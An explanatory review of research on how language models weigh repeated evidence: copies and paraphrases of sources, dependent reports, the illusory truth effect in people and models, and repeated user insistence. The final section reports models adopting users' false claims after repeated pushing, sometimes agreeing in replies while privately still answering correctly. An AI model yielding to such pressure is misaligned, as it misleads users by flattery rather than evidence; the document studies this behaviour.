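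Some models discount speakers who repeat an earlier observation when the prompt states where each report comes from. Zhang and colleagues added a second speaker who passed on the same observation as the first. This changed GPT-5.4's choices by 1.3 points and GPT-6 Sol's by −1.3, neither distinguishable from zero, and Claude Opus 4.7's by 9.7. A second speaker with a separate observation had a much larger effect in all three models, from 27 to 75 points.

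Reports from one source can also be partly independent. Three reporters at one newspaper may share an editor and some notes but do some work of their own. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* calculates exact weights for a simple case in which each report is right 65% of the time. Dependence here means the correlation between one report being right and another from the same source being right. The table shows how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source are worth, and how much weight three models gave them.

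| Dependence | Exact value | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.702 | 1.700 | 1.702 | 2.640 |
| 0.6 | 1.274 | 1.274 | 1.275 | 2.177 |

The two stronger models were almost exactly right, without instructions on how to count the reports. Haiku gave the agreeing reports too much weight. However, the prompts stated how reliable the reports were and how strongly they depended on each other, information that search results normally don't include.

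## Copies and rewordings against independent evidence

Search results rarely show how much one document relies on another, so a model has to judge this from the text. Exact copies are the easiest case, and Kawada and Kellis report that most models discount them much more than the paper's formula for single messages predicts. Rewordings are harder, because a paraphrase of one web page looks much like a second page whose author reached the same conclusion independently.

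### Ten versions of one web page

Naphade built GroupQA, a set of 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions with 15,058 documents, partly to compare these two cases. GPT-4o wrote the questions, which cover 95 subjects and include "Is nuclear power considered renewable?" Naphade turned each question into a positive and a negative statement, searched Google for both, and kept the most relevant paragraph from each page. Two models labelled the side each paragraph took, and a manual check of 100 labels found 99 correct. The paragraphs come without a publisher, date or web address, so a model can judge only the text.

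For about 200 of the questions, Naphade then gave each model up to ten documents that opposed its original answer. In one condition, the documents came from different pages. In the other, they were versions of a single page, rewritten by a GPT-4o model told to keep the meaning and vary the wording. The table shows how many answers flipped and, for those that did, the average number of documents it took.

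| Model | Flipped by distinct documents | Flipped by paraphrases | Distinct documents needed | Paraphrases needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

In all four models, paraphrases flipped more answers than independent documents did. A paraphrase adds no evidence once a model has read the original page, so if the documents were equally strong, independent ones would flip more of a rational reader's answers. Naphade concludes that models mistake repetition for consensus.

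Paraphrases also needed more documents on average to flip an answer, but this average can rise simply because they flipped more answers. If paraphrases flipped every answer that distinct documents did, after the same number of documents, the published averages would require the additional flips to come after an average of 5.3 to 8.4 documents, depending on the model. That is possible, since the maximum was ten. In Llama-3.1-70B, however, distinct documents flipped more answers when there were only one or two documents, and paraphrases overtook them later, so paraphrases started more slowly in at least that model.

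A weakness in the comparison could produce this crossover even if models have no preference for repetition. GroupQA averages 4.5 documents for "Yes" and 4.7 for "No" per question. Most questions therefore don't have ten distinct documents for one side, while a model can write ten paraphrases of any page. Naphade doesn't explain how the experiment handled questions with too few documents. If the experiment stopped at four or five documents for those questions, the paraphrases had more chances to flip the answer.

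The quality of the documents may matter too. The labelling models rated 75% of them as weak evidence, and one of the published examples is just an entry from a list of references. Rewriting may turn a messy excerpt into a clearer argument. Having the same model rewrite each distinct document once would remove this difference. The sample is also small, at 200 questions. A gap of 6 or 7 points, as in Qwen and Llama, could arise by chance in a single model, although paraphrases are less likely to come out ahead by chance in all four.

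The advantage of paraphrases shrank when the prompt already contained one document for each side. Models then changed their answers less often, and in Llama-3.1-70B distinct documents kept more of their effect than paraphrases did. In some smaller models, paraphrases remained stronger. Naphade also reports that step-by-step reasoning shifted probabilities by less than half a percentage point. But the prompt asked for this reasoning after the answer, so the result is weak evidence about models that reason first.

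### The number of documents as a cue

A paraphrase adds both words and a document to the prompt. To separate these effects, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, presented the same 160 words from one document either as a single record or as four 40-word records. Splitting the text raised the probability of the answer it supported, relative to the opposite answer, by 10 to 33 percentage points across four small open models and two sets of questions.

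They also did the reverse, merging four 40-word passages from four different sources into one record. This lowered the same probability by 9 to 32 points. The effect didn't depend on a longer prompt or extra labels. In another test, every prompt had six numbered slots and the same length, and the words filled either one slot or four. The words were more persuasive in four slots in all 16 comparisons.

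These models therefore respond to the number of separate items as well as to their content. This helps explain why a paraphrase can have nearly as much effect as a new source, because both add a document. It can't explain why paraphrases did better in GroupQA, where both conditions added documents. Liu and colleagues also describe an experiment by Ross and colleagues in which duplicates and paraphrases hardly improved answers to questions about fictional facts, while diverse documents improved them a lot. In a task like that, a second source can supply a missing fact that a paraphrase of the first can't. On a disputed question, every document may already contain enough to support an answer.

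### Are larger models harder to move?

Naphade also reports that larger models are less sensitive to documents. The measure is plasticity, the average absolute change in the probability of "Yes" after a model reads all the documents for a question, including those on both sides. The reported values are 0.0074 for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.075 for DeepSeek-R1-8B, a tenfold difference. Naphade also fitted a curve to ten Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 70 billion parameters:

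plasticity = 0.180 · x^(−0.097)

where x is the number of parameters in billions. This curve gives 0.147 at 8 billion parameters and 0.119 at 70 billion, a drop of about a fifth. Its value at 70 billion is 16 times the plasticity reported for Llama-3.1-70B.

The reported plasticities look like the change in each model's mean probability, not the average size of the change per question. With the documents, Llama's mean probability of "Yes" rose from 0.681 to 0.688 and DeepSeek's from 0.551 to 0.629. These differences, 0.007 and 0.078, nearly match the plasticities. If a model's probability rises by 0.3 on one question and falls by 0.3 on another, its mean doesn't change, but its plasticity should be 0.3. Llama also changed its answer on 12.1% of all questions, which would be surprising if its probabilities typically moved by less than one percentage point.

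The curve is therefore the better guide, and it supports only a mild decline with model size. It is based on 100 questions and explains less than half of the variation between models (R² = 0.472). The flip rates for one-sided documents also suggest a small difference, as they are 5 to 7 points lower for Llama-3.1-70B than for DeepSeek-R1-8B.

### What a second report from one source is worth

GroupQA has no correct answer to compare a shift with, because nobody knows how far a second web page on nuclear power should move a reader. The experiment in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* avoids this problem by generating reports from a known process:

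1. Draw a hidden state, 0 or 1. The prior probability of 1 is 25%, 50% or 75%.
2. Let two sources each form a reading of the state. Each reading is right with probability a, independently of the other.
3. Let each source issue three reports of its reading. Each report reverses the reading with probability e, independently of the other reports.

The three reports from a source share any error in its reading, but not the errors made in reporting it. A single report is right with probability

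r = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

The researchers hold r at 0.65 and move the errors between steps 2 and 3. This changes δ, the dependence between a source's reports, without changing how reliable each report is.

When all three reports from a source say 1, the likelihood ratio in favour of 1 is

[a(1 − e)³ + (1 − a)e³] / [(1 − a)(1 − e)³ + ae³]

At δ = 0.3, a is 0.749 and e is 0.199, so the ratio is 2.87. For a single report, the ratio is 0.65/0.35, or 1.86. The natural logs of these ratios are 1.05 and 0.62. Dividing the first by the second gives 1.70, so the three reports provide as much evidence as 1.70 independent ones.

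| Dependence (δ) | Second agreeing report adds | Third adds | All three are worth | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | none |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 1.70 | 1.77 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 1.27 | 1.28 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last column follows from the same formula. After enough agreeing reports, it is clear what the source's reading was, and the only real doubt is whether that reading is right, so the ratio approaches a/(1 − a). At δ = 0.3, a thousand agreeing reports from one source would provide only as much evidence as 1.77 independent ones. Levelling off is the right response, but it should happen within the first few reports and at a height that depends on δ.

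In the first row, the three reports share a source but still count as much as three independent reports, because all the errors occur in step 3 and are independent of each other. For example, three clerks might each copy a number from the same accurate register and make their own mistakes. So knowing that reports share a source is not enough to determine how much to discount them.

If a source's reports split two to one, together they count as exactly one report for the majority side, at any dependence below 1. The two likelihoods are e(1 − e)r and e(1 − e)(1 − r), so e(1 − e) cancels and leaves r/(1 − r), the same ratio as for a single report.

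Suppose the prior is 50%, δ is 0.3, one source reports 1 three times, and the other reports 1, 0 and 1. The first source should count as 1.70 reports of 1 and the second as 1, and the total of 2.70 gives state 1 a probability of 84%. Treating all six reports as independent gives 92%, because 1s outnumber 0s by four. Using only the first report from each source gives 78%.

### A copy, a paraphrase or a new report

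The researchers tested four closed models on 2,976 such cases. Claude Opus 5.5 came within 0.001 of the exact probability in all but two cases, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in all but one. Claude Haiku 5.5 overvalued agreeing reports, counting three as 2.9 reports even when the second and third added nothing. Two open models, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma-3-27B, counted them as 3.4 and 5.5. GPT-6 Luna undervalued the reports and often just repeated the prior.

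A separate test on 240 cases compared kinds of repetition directly. The researchers replaced the third report from one source with a new report, or with an exact copy or a paraphrase of the second report. Only the new report adds some evidence.

Opus and Sol, the two strongest models, gave the new report 1.00 times its proper additional weight. Rewording had almost no effect of its own on them, in contrast to the GroupQA results. Their responses to the copy and the paraphrase differed by at most 0.0006 of a report. Haiku gave the new report 1.2 to 2.8 times its proper weight, and Luna showed no clear response to it.

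But these models were told how to identify the copies. Every line had a report number and an origin number. According to the instructions, a line whose origin number differed from its report number repeated an earlier report and added no new noise. The test therefore measures whether a model can apply information about copies, while a reader of web pages must also work out which pages are copies.

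Opus and Sol could also reason before answering, at a low setting, while Haiku and Luna ran with reasoning switched off. This may partly explain the gap between the two pairs. Haiku could still write out some working in its reply. When a later version of the prompt included an instruction not to, Haiku's average reply fell from 189 tokens to 15, and its nearly exact answers fell from 375 to 75 out of 998.

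### Telling a model to count each source once

A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once. The researchers tested a precise version, which told the model to use only the earliest report from each source. Because the process is known, they could calculate this rule's error before running any model, as the average squared difference between the rule's probability and the exact one. The table compares this error with those of two other rules and of Haiku's actual answers.

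| Dependence (δ) | Count every report | Use the first report per source | One majority vote per source | Haiku without the instruction | Haiku with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.043 |
| 0.3 | 0.009 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.019 | 0.025 |
| 0.6 | 0.021 | 0.012 | 0.001 | 0.022 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 0.030 | 0 | 0 | 0.031 | 0.001 |

Opus and Sol followed the instruction in every case, to within 0.001, and this made their answers less accurate whenever the reports were not fully dependent. At δ = 0, their error rose from almost nothing to 0.044. Because the six reports are unreliable, even a perfect reader has an average squared error of 0.133 against the true hidden state, so the instruction increased the total error by about a third.

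For Haiku, the same instruction made answers worse when dependence between reports was low and better when it was high. Haiku followed the rule closely throughout, so the reversal came from the rule itself and from Haiku's default behavior. Without the instruction, Haiku gave dependent reports too much weight, an error that is small when the reports are nearly independent and becomes large as they approach being copies.

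Luna improved for a different reason. At δ = 0 its error fell from 0.079 to 0.065, even though it gave the rule's answer in only one of the 415 cases where that answer differed from the prior. The instruction seems to have made Luna give the reports somewhat more weight, which helped because it had been giving them too little. At the other levels of dependence, its improvement was too small to distinguish from zero.

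Much of the loss comes from this particular rule. Taking the majority of each source's three reports also gives each source one vote, but the loss at δ = 0 is less than half as large because this method doesn't discard a source's later corrections. A milder note, which told models that copies add nothing and warned against both over- and under-counting, did almost no harm to any of the four. But it helped Haiku much less at full dependence, reducing the error by 0.003, compared with 0.030 for the strict instruction.

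Developers usually don't know how much real documents depend on one another, so they can't look up the right row of the table. The researchers suggest running the model with and without the instruction on questions with known answers, and comparing the squared errors of its probabilities. The difference is an estimate of the instruction's benefit, and finding it doesn't require calculating an exact posterior.

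### Recognising a shared source without discounting it

Opus and Sol used information about dependence almost perfectly when the prompt gave it as numbers. In other experiments, which describe the same kind of relationship in words, a model may correctly identify a shared source and still give an answer that doesn't account for it.

Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models on 500 invented scenarios in which speakers pass on observations about a disputed fact. They asked the models where the reports came from in some requests and which answer the evidence supported in others. The table shows results for four models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. The last three columns give the change in each model's choices in percentage points.

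| Model | Questions about origin answered correctly | Same report repeated | Separate observations instead of a shared one | The same change, with other cues also varying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | +2.7 | +75.0 | +70.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.4% | +17.3 | +27.0 | +55.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | −23.0 | +42.3 | +0.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100% | −7.0 | +20.0 | +0.4 |

GPT-6 Sol had information on where every report came from, and in the simpler comparison it gave separate observations more weight. That effect disappeared when the scenarios also varied the speakers' track records and the clarity of the evidence. There, track records alone shifted GPT-6 Sol's choices by 94.3 points, so other factors could have very little effect. GPT-5.4 relied mainly on whether the reports were independent, and track records shifted its choices by only 10.9 points. Zhang and colleagues don't assign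 a correct answer to these conflicts, so a small effect isn't always a mistake.

The repetition column is easier to judge, because repeating the same report should not change the answer. GPT-5.4 came close to that. Claude Opus 4.7 moved towards the repeated answer, while GPT-6 Sol moved 23 points away from it.

How the prompt presents the evidence also matters. Zhang and colleagues gave three Qwen models prompts that restated facts already in the scenario. Listing these facts by source and observation, instead of restating them in prose, raised the effect of separate observations by about 10 points in the two 27-billion-parameter models. In the 9-billion-parameter model, adding a general rule for weighing evidence to the same list raised the effect from 36.2 to 58.2 points. None of these additions contained new evidence, so part of the gap between recognising a source and using that knowledge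 comes from how the task is set up.

Krishna and colleagues found the same gap in an experiment with real medical publications. GPT-5.5 recognised papers from the same trial when asked directly, but counted them as independent when assessing a claim. For example, it marked a later analysis of STRIVE, a trial of the migraine drug erenumab, as independent corroboration, although the prompt already contained the trial's main paper.

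On two later topics, early treatment of HIV and drug combinations for lung cancer, Krishna and colleagues added an instruction to combine evidence by trial. The instruction reduced GPT-5.5's errors from four in five calls to none on each topic, and the model still credited the separate trial every time. Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B kept making the error in all five calls on each topic, so the instruction works only for some models.

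One explanation is that GPT-5.5 has information about how the papers are related but doesn't retrieve it during another task. The two tasks ran as separate calls, so its correct answer about the trials was not in the prompt when it assessed the claim. Another explanation is that it treats support from another paper as "independent corroboration" unless the prompt defines the term more strictly. The effect of the instruction is consistent with both explanations.

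The practical harm is also uncertain. The main measure is this label, not the model's confidence in the claim, so a wrong label shows that the model miscounted the trials but not how much the mistake changed the verdict. A second paper on the same trial can also add useful detail, much as a second report from one source adds something when δ is below 1.

Asking a model what influenced its answer isn't a reliable way to find out either. Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document would change its answer most if removed, then removed each document in turn to check. The model was right on 26% of 200 questions. With about nine documents per question, guessing would be right about 11% of the time.

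### What stated parameters leave out

The prompts in the exact-posterior test state how reliable the reports are and how strongly they depend on each other, which ordinary web pages don't. The model only has to calculate the answer, and current models do this well, especially when they can reason first.

The researchers examined this by replacing a, e and δ in 998 cases with one of four verbal levels of dependence, while still stating the prior and the reliability of a single report. Opus and Sol had both matched the exact probability in all 998 cases when given every number. With the verbal descriptions, Opus matched it in 319 cases and Sol in 435. This drop exaggerates the problem, since no reader could derive an exact value from a verbal description. Both models still adjusted in the right direction, giving agreeing reports relatively less weight when the prompt described stronger dependence.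 At δ = 0.3, Opus gave three agreeing reports a value of 1.86 instead of 1.70.

Even in this version, the model is told which reports share a source, and that often can't be determined from the text alone. Liu and colleagues state formally that a method can recover the true grouping from the text with certainty only if identical texts always have the same grouping. Otherwise, a better model can guess more accurately but can't remove the ambiguity.

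Metales and colleagues measured how much the text does reveal. They had three models rewrite 200 news articles in new words, and software that compares short runs of words linked none of the rewrites to their originals. They then tried comparing names, dates, numbers and quotations:

novelty = items in the later article that are missing from the earlier one / all items in the later article

An article counted as a copy if its novelty was below 0.4. This threshold caught 91% of the rewrites by phi4, which was told to keep every name and number, and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 pairs of independent reports. But it caught only 11 of 63 pairs of articles that journalists had based on a shared source. Journalists who rework an agency story usually add names and figures of their own. The median novelty was 0.57 for these articles and 0.68 for independent reports.

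## Truth ratings after repeated exposure

The experiments so far asked models to choose an answer or to accept or reject a claim. Psychologists have long studied a more gradual effect of repetition. People tend to rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before, even if they have learned nothing new about it in the meantime. This is the illusory truth effect, which Hasher and colleagues first reported in 1977. Two groups of researchers have looked for it in language models by asking for ratings. (Naphade also uses the name for the effect of paraphrases in GroupQA.)

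### The effect in people

In a typical experiment, participants read a list of statements such as "The gestation period of a giraffe is 425 days", often while rating how interesting each one is. Later they rate the truth of statements in a second list, which mixes some from the first list with new ones. The effect is the average truth rating of the repeated statements minus that of the new ones.

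*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which suggests that some small studies with weak results were never published. Corrected for this, the average effect was g = 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a g of 0.37 means that a random repeated statement gets a higher rating than a random new one about 60% of the time. The shift in raw ratings can be small. In the replication study *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, trivia statements had an average rating of 2.80 when new and 2.95 when repeated.

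Most studies repeat a statement no more than three times. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed statements up to 9 times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another. A week later, participants rated the statements from 1 (not truthful) to 6 (very truthful).

| Earlier showings | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 18 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
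| First experiment (51 people) | 3.76 | 4.27 | 4.51 | 4.49 | 4.49 | 4.69 | | |
| Second experiment (57 people) | 3.64 | 4.26 | | | | 4.78 | 4.72 | 4.87 |

In the second experiment, the first showing raised the rating by 0.62 points and the next 26 together raised it by 0.61. Hassan and Barber describe the curve as logarithmic, though they found no significant gain beyond nine showings. A logarithm never levels off, but the curve has to flatten eventually because a rating can't go above 6.

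The effect of repetition also depends on the conditions of the first exposure. Ye and colleagues report an effect of 0.10 when participants judged the truth of the statements during the first exposure, compared with 0.42 when they did an unrelated task. If participants were given a sign that the statement was false, such as an unreliable source or later feedback, the effect reversed to −0.18.

### Two explanations

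The usual explanation is that repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people take that ease, called fluency, as a sign of truth. In support, Hassan and Barber cite studies in which people rated statements as more true when the font was easy to read or the speech was easy to understand. Ye and colleagues add that the effect can reverse when participants learn to associate ease with falsehood.

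Fluency probably doesn't fully explain why repeated statements get higher truth ratings. *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* notes that other ways of making statements easier to process, such as changing their visual contrast, have had mixed results. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* finds that repetition speeds up reading but also makes people more inclined to answer "true", which can partly account for a higher truth rating.

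Orchinik, Rand and Bhui (2024), in *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*, argue that the effect is a sensible response to sources that usually tell the truth. As a simplified example, suppose a source is 1.5 times as likely to make any given true statement as any given false one, and chooses afresh each time it speaks. Each hearing then multiplies the odds of truth by 1.5, so the probability that a statement is true rises from 50% to 60%, 69% and 77% after one, two and three hearings. If the source is instead half as likely to make a given true statement as a given false one, the probability falls to 33%, 20% and 11%. The argument applies only if each repeat is a new choice by the source, so it doesn't cover mere copies.

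This account predicts a weaker effect when most statements are false. Orchinik and colleagues tested the prediction with news headlines. In the first phase, one group saw 16 headlines of which 12 were true, and the other saw 16 of which only 4 were true. Both groups later saw three of the true headlines and three of the false ones again. According to the abstract of *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* (4,947 participants), the effect was substantially smaller in the mostly false group, and most of that group didn't show it at all. Some participants appeared to believe a headline less when they saw it again.

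Other evidence fits the rational account less well. Ye and colleagues found that, across studies, the share of true statements did not affect the size of the effect, and *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* reports the effect both in settings with little advertising and in settings with a lot of it. This may be because researchers usually pick statements whose truth participants don't know. Participants who don't notice that a list is mostly false can't adjust to it.

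### Why one rating scale isn't enough

Repetition also makes people like things more, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. A language model might similarly give higher ratings to any statement that has already appeared in its prompt, whatever quality it is asked to rate. It would then rate a repeated statement as more true, but also as more important, interesting or cheerful.

Both model experiments therefore used four scales: truth, importance, interest and sentiment (from sad to cheerful). Repetition could raise only the truth ratings (a truth-specific boost) or the ratings on all four scales (a general boost). Someone who becomes more convinced that "Bullying in childhood has a lasting impact" has no reason to find the sentence more cheerful, so a rise in cheerfulness would suggest an effect of familiarity.

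### One earlier exposure in text-davinci-003

Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, compared 1,000 people with 1,000 simulated participants. The model was text-davinci-003, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that has long been out of date. The researchers wrote 100 new statements, such as "London is closer to New York than to Rome", and ran the test in two steps:

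1. The model rated 32 statements, each on one of the four scales, from 1 to 6.
2. A second prompt restated those statements with the ratings the model had given. The model then rated 32 statements, of which 16 were new and 16 came from the first step.

The human participants rated the same sequences of statements. The table shows how much an earlier exposure changed the rating of a statement that would otherwise score 3.5, the middle of the scale.

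| Second rating | First rating | People | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | another scale | +0.26 | +0.54 |
| Interest | another scale | −0.03 | −0.20 |
| Sentiment | another scale | −0.04 | +0.03 |
| Importance | another scale | −0.11 | 0.00 |
| Truth | truth | −0.07 | 0.00 |

Only the two changes in the first row were statistically significant. In both people and the model, the boost was specific to truth ratings and disappeared when the first rating was also about truth. The boost was about twice as large in the model.

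That last match may be a coincidence. People who first judge whether a statement is true may draw on what they know, and then rely less on how easy the statement is to read when they rate it again. The model's second prompt restated its earlier truth rating, so repeating that number would produce a change of zero.

The model's starting ratings also differed from people's. It gave "Spiders have exactly six legs" an average truth rating of 6.0, while people gave it 2.0. The effect of exposure varied more between statements for the model than for people, so the averages in the table describe a typical human response to a single statement better than a typical model response.

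### One post in five news feeds

In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) reused the 100 statements in a simulation of social media to study whether models can stand in for people in research on how misinformation spreads. They tested four small models: Gemma-3-4b, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-5-nano.

In each run, the model was told to act as a Twitter/X user and saw five feeds of four posts each. One post appeared in every feed, and the other 15 appeared once. The model could reshare each post, comment on it or do nothing. In the same conversation, it then rated the repeated post and three statements it had not seen from 1 to 7 on one of the scales. With ten sets of feeds for each statement and three runs of each set, the experiment produced 336,000 ratings.

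The next table shows the average rating of repeated statements minus that of unseen ones. Bouleimen and colleagues estimated these values with a statistical model that accounts for differences among statements and among feeds.

| Scale | Gemma-3-4b | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-nano | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | +0.98 | +1.01 | −0.04 (not significant) | +0.10 |
| Importance | +0.61 | +1.18 | 0.00 (not significant) | −0.15 |
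| Interest | +0.08 | +0.53 | −0.26 | −0.11 |
| Sentiment | +0.70 | +0.38 | −0.08 | −0.32 |

Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that Gemma shows an illusory truth effect, because repetition raised its truth ratings more than any other rating. They attribute Qwen's results to mere exposure, because its importance ratings rose even more than its truth ratings. GPT-5-nano showed no effect on truth and rated repeated posts as less interesting. Llama's truth ratings rose slightly, but its ratings on the other three scales fell.

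Gemma and Qwen differ less than these labels suggest. Gemma's ratings of importance and sentiment also rose by more than half a point, which didn't happen in people or in text-davinci-003. Repetition therefore seems to raise Gemma's ratings in general, with an additional increase for truth. Qwen's truth ratings rose more than its interest and sentiment ratings, so its classification depends on its importance ratings alone.

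A point on one scale may also not be comparable to a point on another. If a model rates nearly every statement as neither sad nor cheerful, a strong effect on sentiment may change the rating only slightly. Dividing each change by the usual spread of ratings on that scale would make the comparison fairer.

### Offset and tilt

An average can hide large differences between statements. Both groups of researchers therefore fitted a straight line that predicts a statement's rating after exposure from its rating without exposure. For the scale from 1 to 7, the formula is

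r′ = r + offset + (r − 4) × tilt

where r is the average rating of the unseen statement and r′ its average rating after repetition. The offset is the change for a statement that starts at 4, the midpoint. The tilt shows how the change depends on the starting point. If it is negative, statements with low ratings gain more than statements with high ones.

For Gemma's truth ratings, the offset was 0.868 and the tilt −0.365 at the higher of two temperature settings.

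| Rating when unseen | Calculation | Predicted rating when repeated |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (probably false) | 2 + 0.868 + 0.730 | 3.6 |
| 4 (uncertain) | 4 + 0.868 + 0 | 4.9 |
| 6 (probably true) | 6 + 0.868 − 0.730 | 6.1 |

The statement that starts at 2 gains the most, but its rating ends close to "uncertain", still on the false side. The rise could mean that repetition made the model less sure such statements were false, not that the model accepted them. Growing uncertainty can't explain the middle row, where the rating moves away from "uncertain". According to the line, statements that start between about 2.6 and 4 cross from the false side to the true side.

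The tilt may also explain why Gemma's truth ratings didn't rise significantly for the ten statements that were opinions, such as "Slavery is evil". The formula predicts no gain for statements that start at about 6.4 or higher, and a model is likely to give some of these opinions very high ratings. But with only ten statements, it is hard to rule out that Gemma's truth boost is limited to factual claims.

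### Temperature and surrounding posts

Bouleimen and colleagues ran the three open models at temperatures of 0.1 and 1.0. Temperature made no significant difference, and it changed no truth-rating offset by more than 0.05.

They call this unexpected, but temperature mainly affects how much ratings vary, not their average over many statements. Suppose a model at a temperature of 1 has a 60% chance of rating a statement 3 and a 40% chance of rating it 4. The average rating is 3.4, and it falls to about 3.02 at a temperature of 0.1. For other statements, lowering the temperature raises the average, so most of the difference cancels out over 100 statements.

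They also conclude that the models gave practically identical ratings across three runs of the same prompt. Their evidence is that the run explained almost none of the variation in ratings. But random variation would give the same result, because it wouldn't make one run's ratings higher overall than another's. Comparing the individual ratings across runs would settle the question.

The surrounding posts appear to affect ratings a great deal. Differences between sets of feeds accounted for 25.3% of the variation in ratings, about as much as differences between the statements themselves (24.3%). Repetition, the scale and the choice of model together explained only 6.4%. The boosts in Gemma and Qwen are still well established because they are averages over thousands of ratings, but they are little help in predicting how a model will rate a single post in a given feed. The figures also don't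 show which features of a feed matter, and the context includes the model's own comments and the ratings it has just given to other statements.

### Similar ratings, possibly different causes

The boosts in Gemma and Qwen are about as large as the human effect. In Hassan and Barber's first experiment, ratings were 0.73 points higher after five showings, or 15% of the scale's range. The rises were 16% of the range in Gemma and 17% in Qwen. But people gave their ratings a week later, from memory, while the models still had all five copies in their context and could attend to the exact words.

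Repeated statements also differ from unseen ones because the model may have already acted on them. In a sample conversation that Bouleimen and colleagues print, the model reshares the repeated post in the last two feeds and then rates it as possibly true. It may have chosen that rating to stay consistent with its resharing. Comparing the ratings of repeated posts that a model reshared with those it ignored would help separate this effect from that of repetition. Plain copying is a less likely cause, because the feeds contain no ratings to copy.

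Griffin and colleagues list four kinds of explanation for the effect in a model, which can overlap:

- Something inside the model registers that a statement has appeared before and makes the label "true" more likely, much as fluency does in people.
- Part of how people use the word "true" is that they apply it to things they have often heard, and the model has learned this use.
- The training text contains traces of people who came to believe repeated claims, and the model imitates them.
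- The model has learned a pattern that doesn't exist in its training text.

Repetition might raise a statement's truth rating by making the statement more predictable to the model. This explanation is somewhat plausible because the work on self-reinforcement showed that a repeated sentence becomes more predictable, but ratings alone can't distinguish it from the alternatives. Researchers could test it by making a statement more predictable without repeating it, for instance by rewording it, and checking whether its rating rises by a similar amount.

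The rational account can't easily explain the boosts in Gemma and Qwen. Of the 100 statements, 65 were false and 25 true, so a typical feed contained more falsehoods than truths. Feeds like that weakened the effect considerably in people. The two models may not have detected the poor quality of the feeds, or may have failed to adjust to it. Gemma's average truth rating for unseen statements was 3.8, close to "uncertain". Bouleimen and colleagues didn't vary the share of false posts, so their results can't show whether the boost depends on it.

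They suggest Gemma as the closest match to people for simulations of misinformation. But a simulation that tests a warning label or a cleaner news feed needs a model whose boost shrinks under the same conditions as the human effect, not just one with a similar average boost. The human effect shrinks when people judge a statement's truth the first time they see it, reverses when they learn that the statement is false, and weakens when most statements are false. The news-feed experiment tested none of these conditions in Gemma.

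## Repeated insistence in conversation

The model could ignore the repeated post in the news-feed experiment, but a user who repeats a claim in conversation is responding to the model's previous reply. That reply, in which the model defended its answer, hedged or conceded, stays in the context. A change of answer can therefore come from the repeated claim, the user's displeasure, training that rewards agreement with users, or the model's own earlier words.

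### Four turns of one claim

Xu and colleagues, whose ratio between turns Hu and colleagues borrowed, ran an early test of this in 2023. In *The Earth is Flat because*, they tried to mislead five models in three steps:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question that includes the option "don't know", and continue only if the model answers correctly.
2. State a wrong answer, for example that a whale swallowed Noah (in the Bible it was Jonah). Then send up to three more messages. With plain repetition, each is the same statement after the words "I believe". Other conversations use a logical argument, the speaker's credentials or an emotional appeal.
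3. After every message, ask the question again without recording this exchange in the conversation. Stop once the model no longer gives the correct answer.

The misinformed rate after turn n is

MR(n) = initially correct answers that are wrong by turn n / all initially correct answers

With repetition alone, MR(4) was 1.44 to 1.68 times MR(1) for ChatGPT and 1.42 to 2.00 times for GPT-4, depending on the question set. The first statement therefore accounted for 50% to 70% of the wrong answers, and the three repeats accounted for the rest.

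Part of this growth may be chance, since a model whose answers vary could err at each additional turn. A model that erred at random in 3% of checks would have erred at least once in 3% of conversations after one turn and in 11% after four. A control with four neutral messages would measure this effect.

The unrecorded question is the most useful part of the design because it shows whether ChatGPT changed its answer or only agreed with the user. In 26% to 46% of conversations, depending on the questions, ChatGPT at some point agreed with the false claim in its reply but still answered the unrecorded question correctly. Judged by the replies alone, these conversations would count as flips.

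Logical appeals were the most effective strategy in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, appeals to credentials in the other 5, and repetition in none. But the appeals also added passages of invented evidence, so their advantage over repetition may come from the extra content.

Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, tested eight recent models on 200 questions with reasoning switched off. After the model's first answer, the user pushed a different answer for three turns, using increasingly direct wording but keeping the content the same. In some conversations, a fallacy or an emotional appeal came before the same push. By the last turn, the models had adopted the user's answer in 15.0% of conversations with plain repetition, 12.9% with fallacies and 13.2% with emotional appeals. Adding rhetoric without evidence for the specific claim did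 not raise this rate above that of plain repetition.

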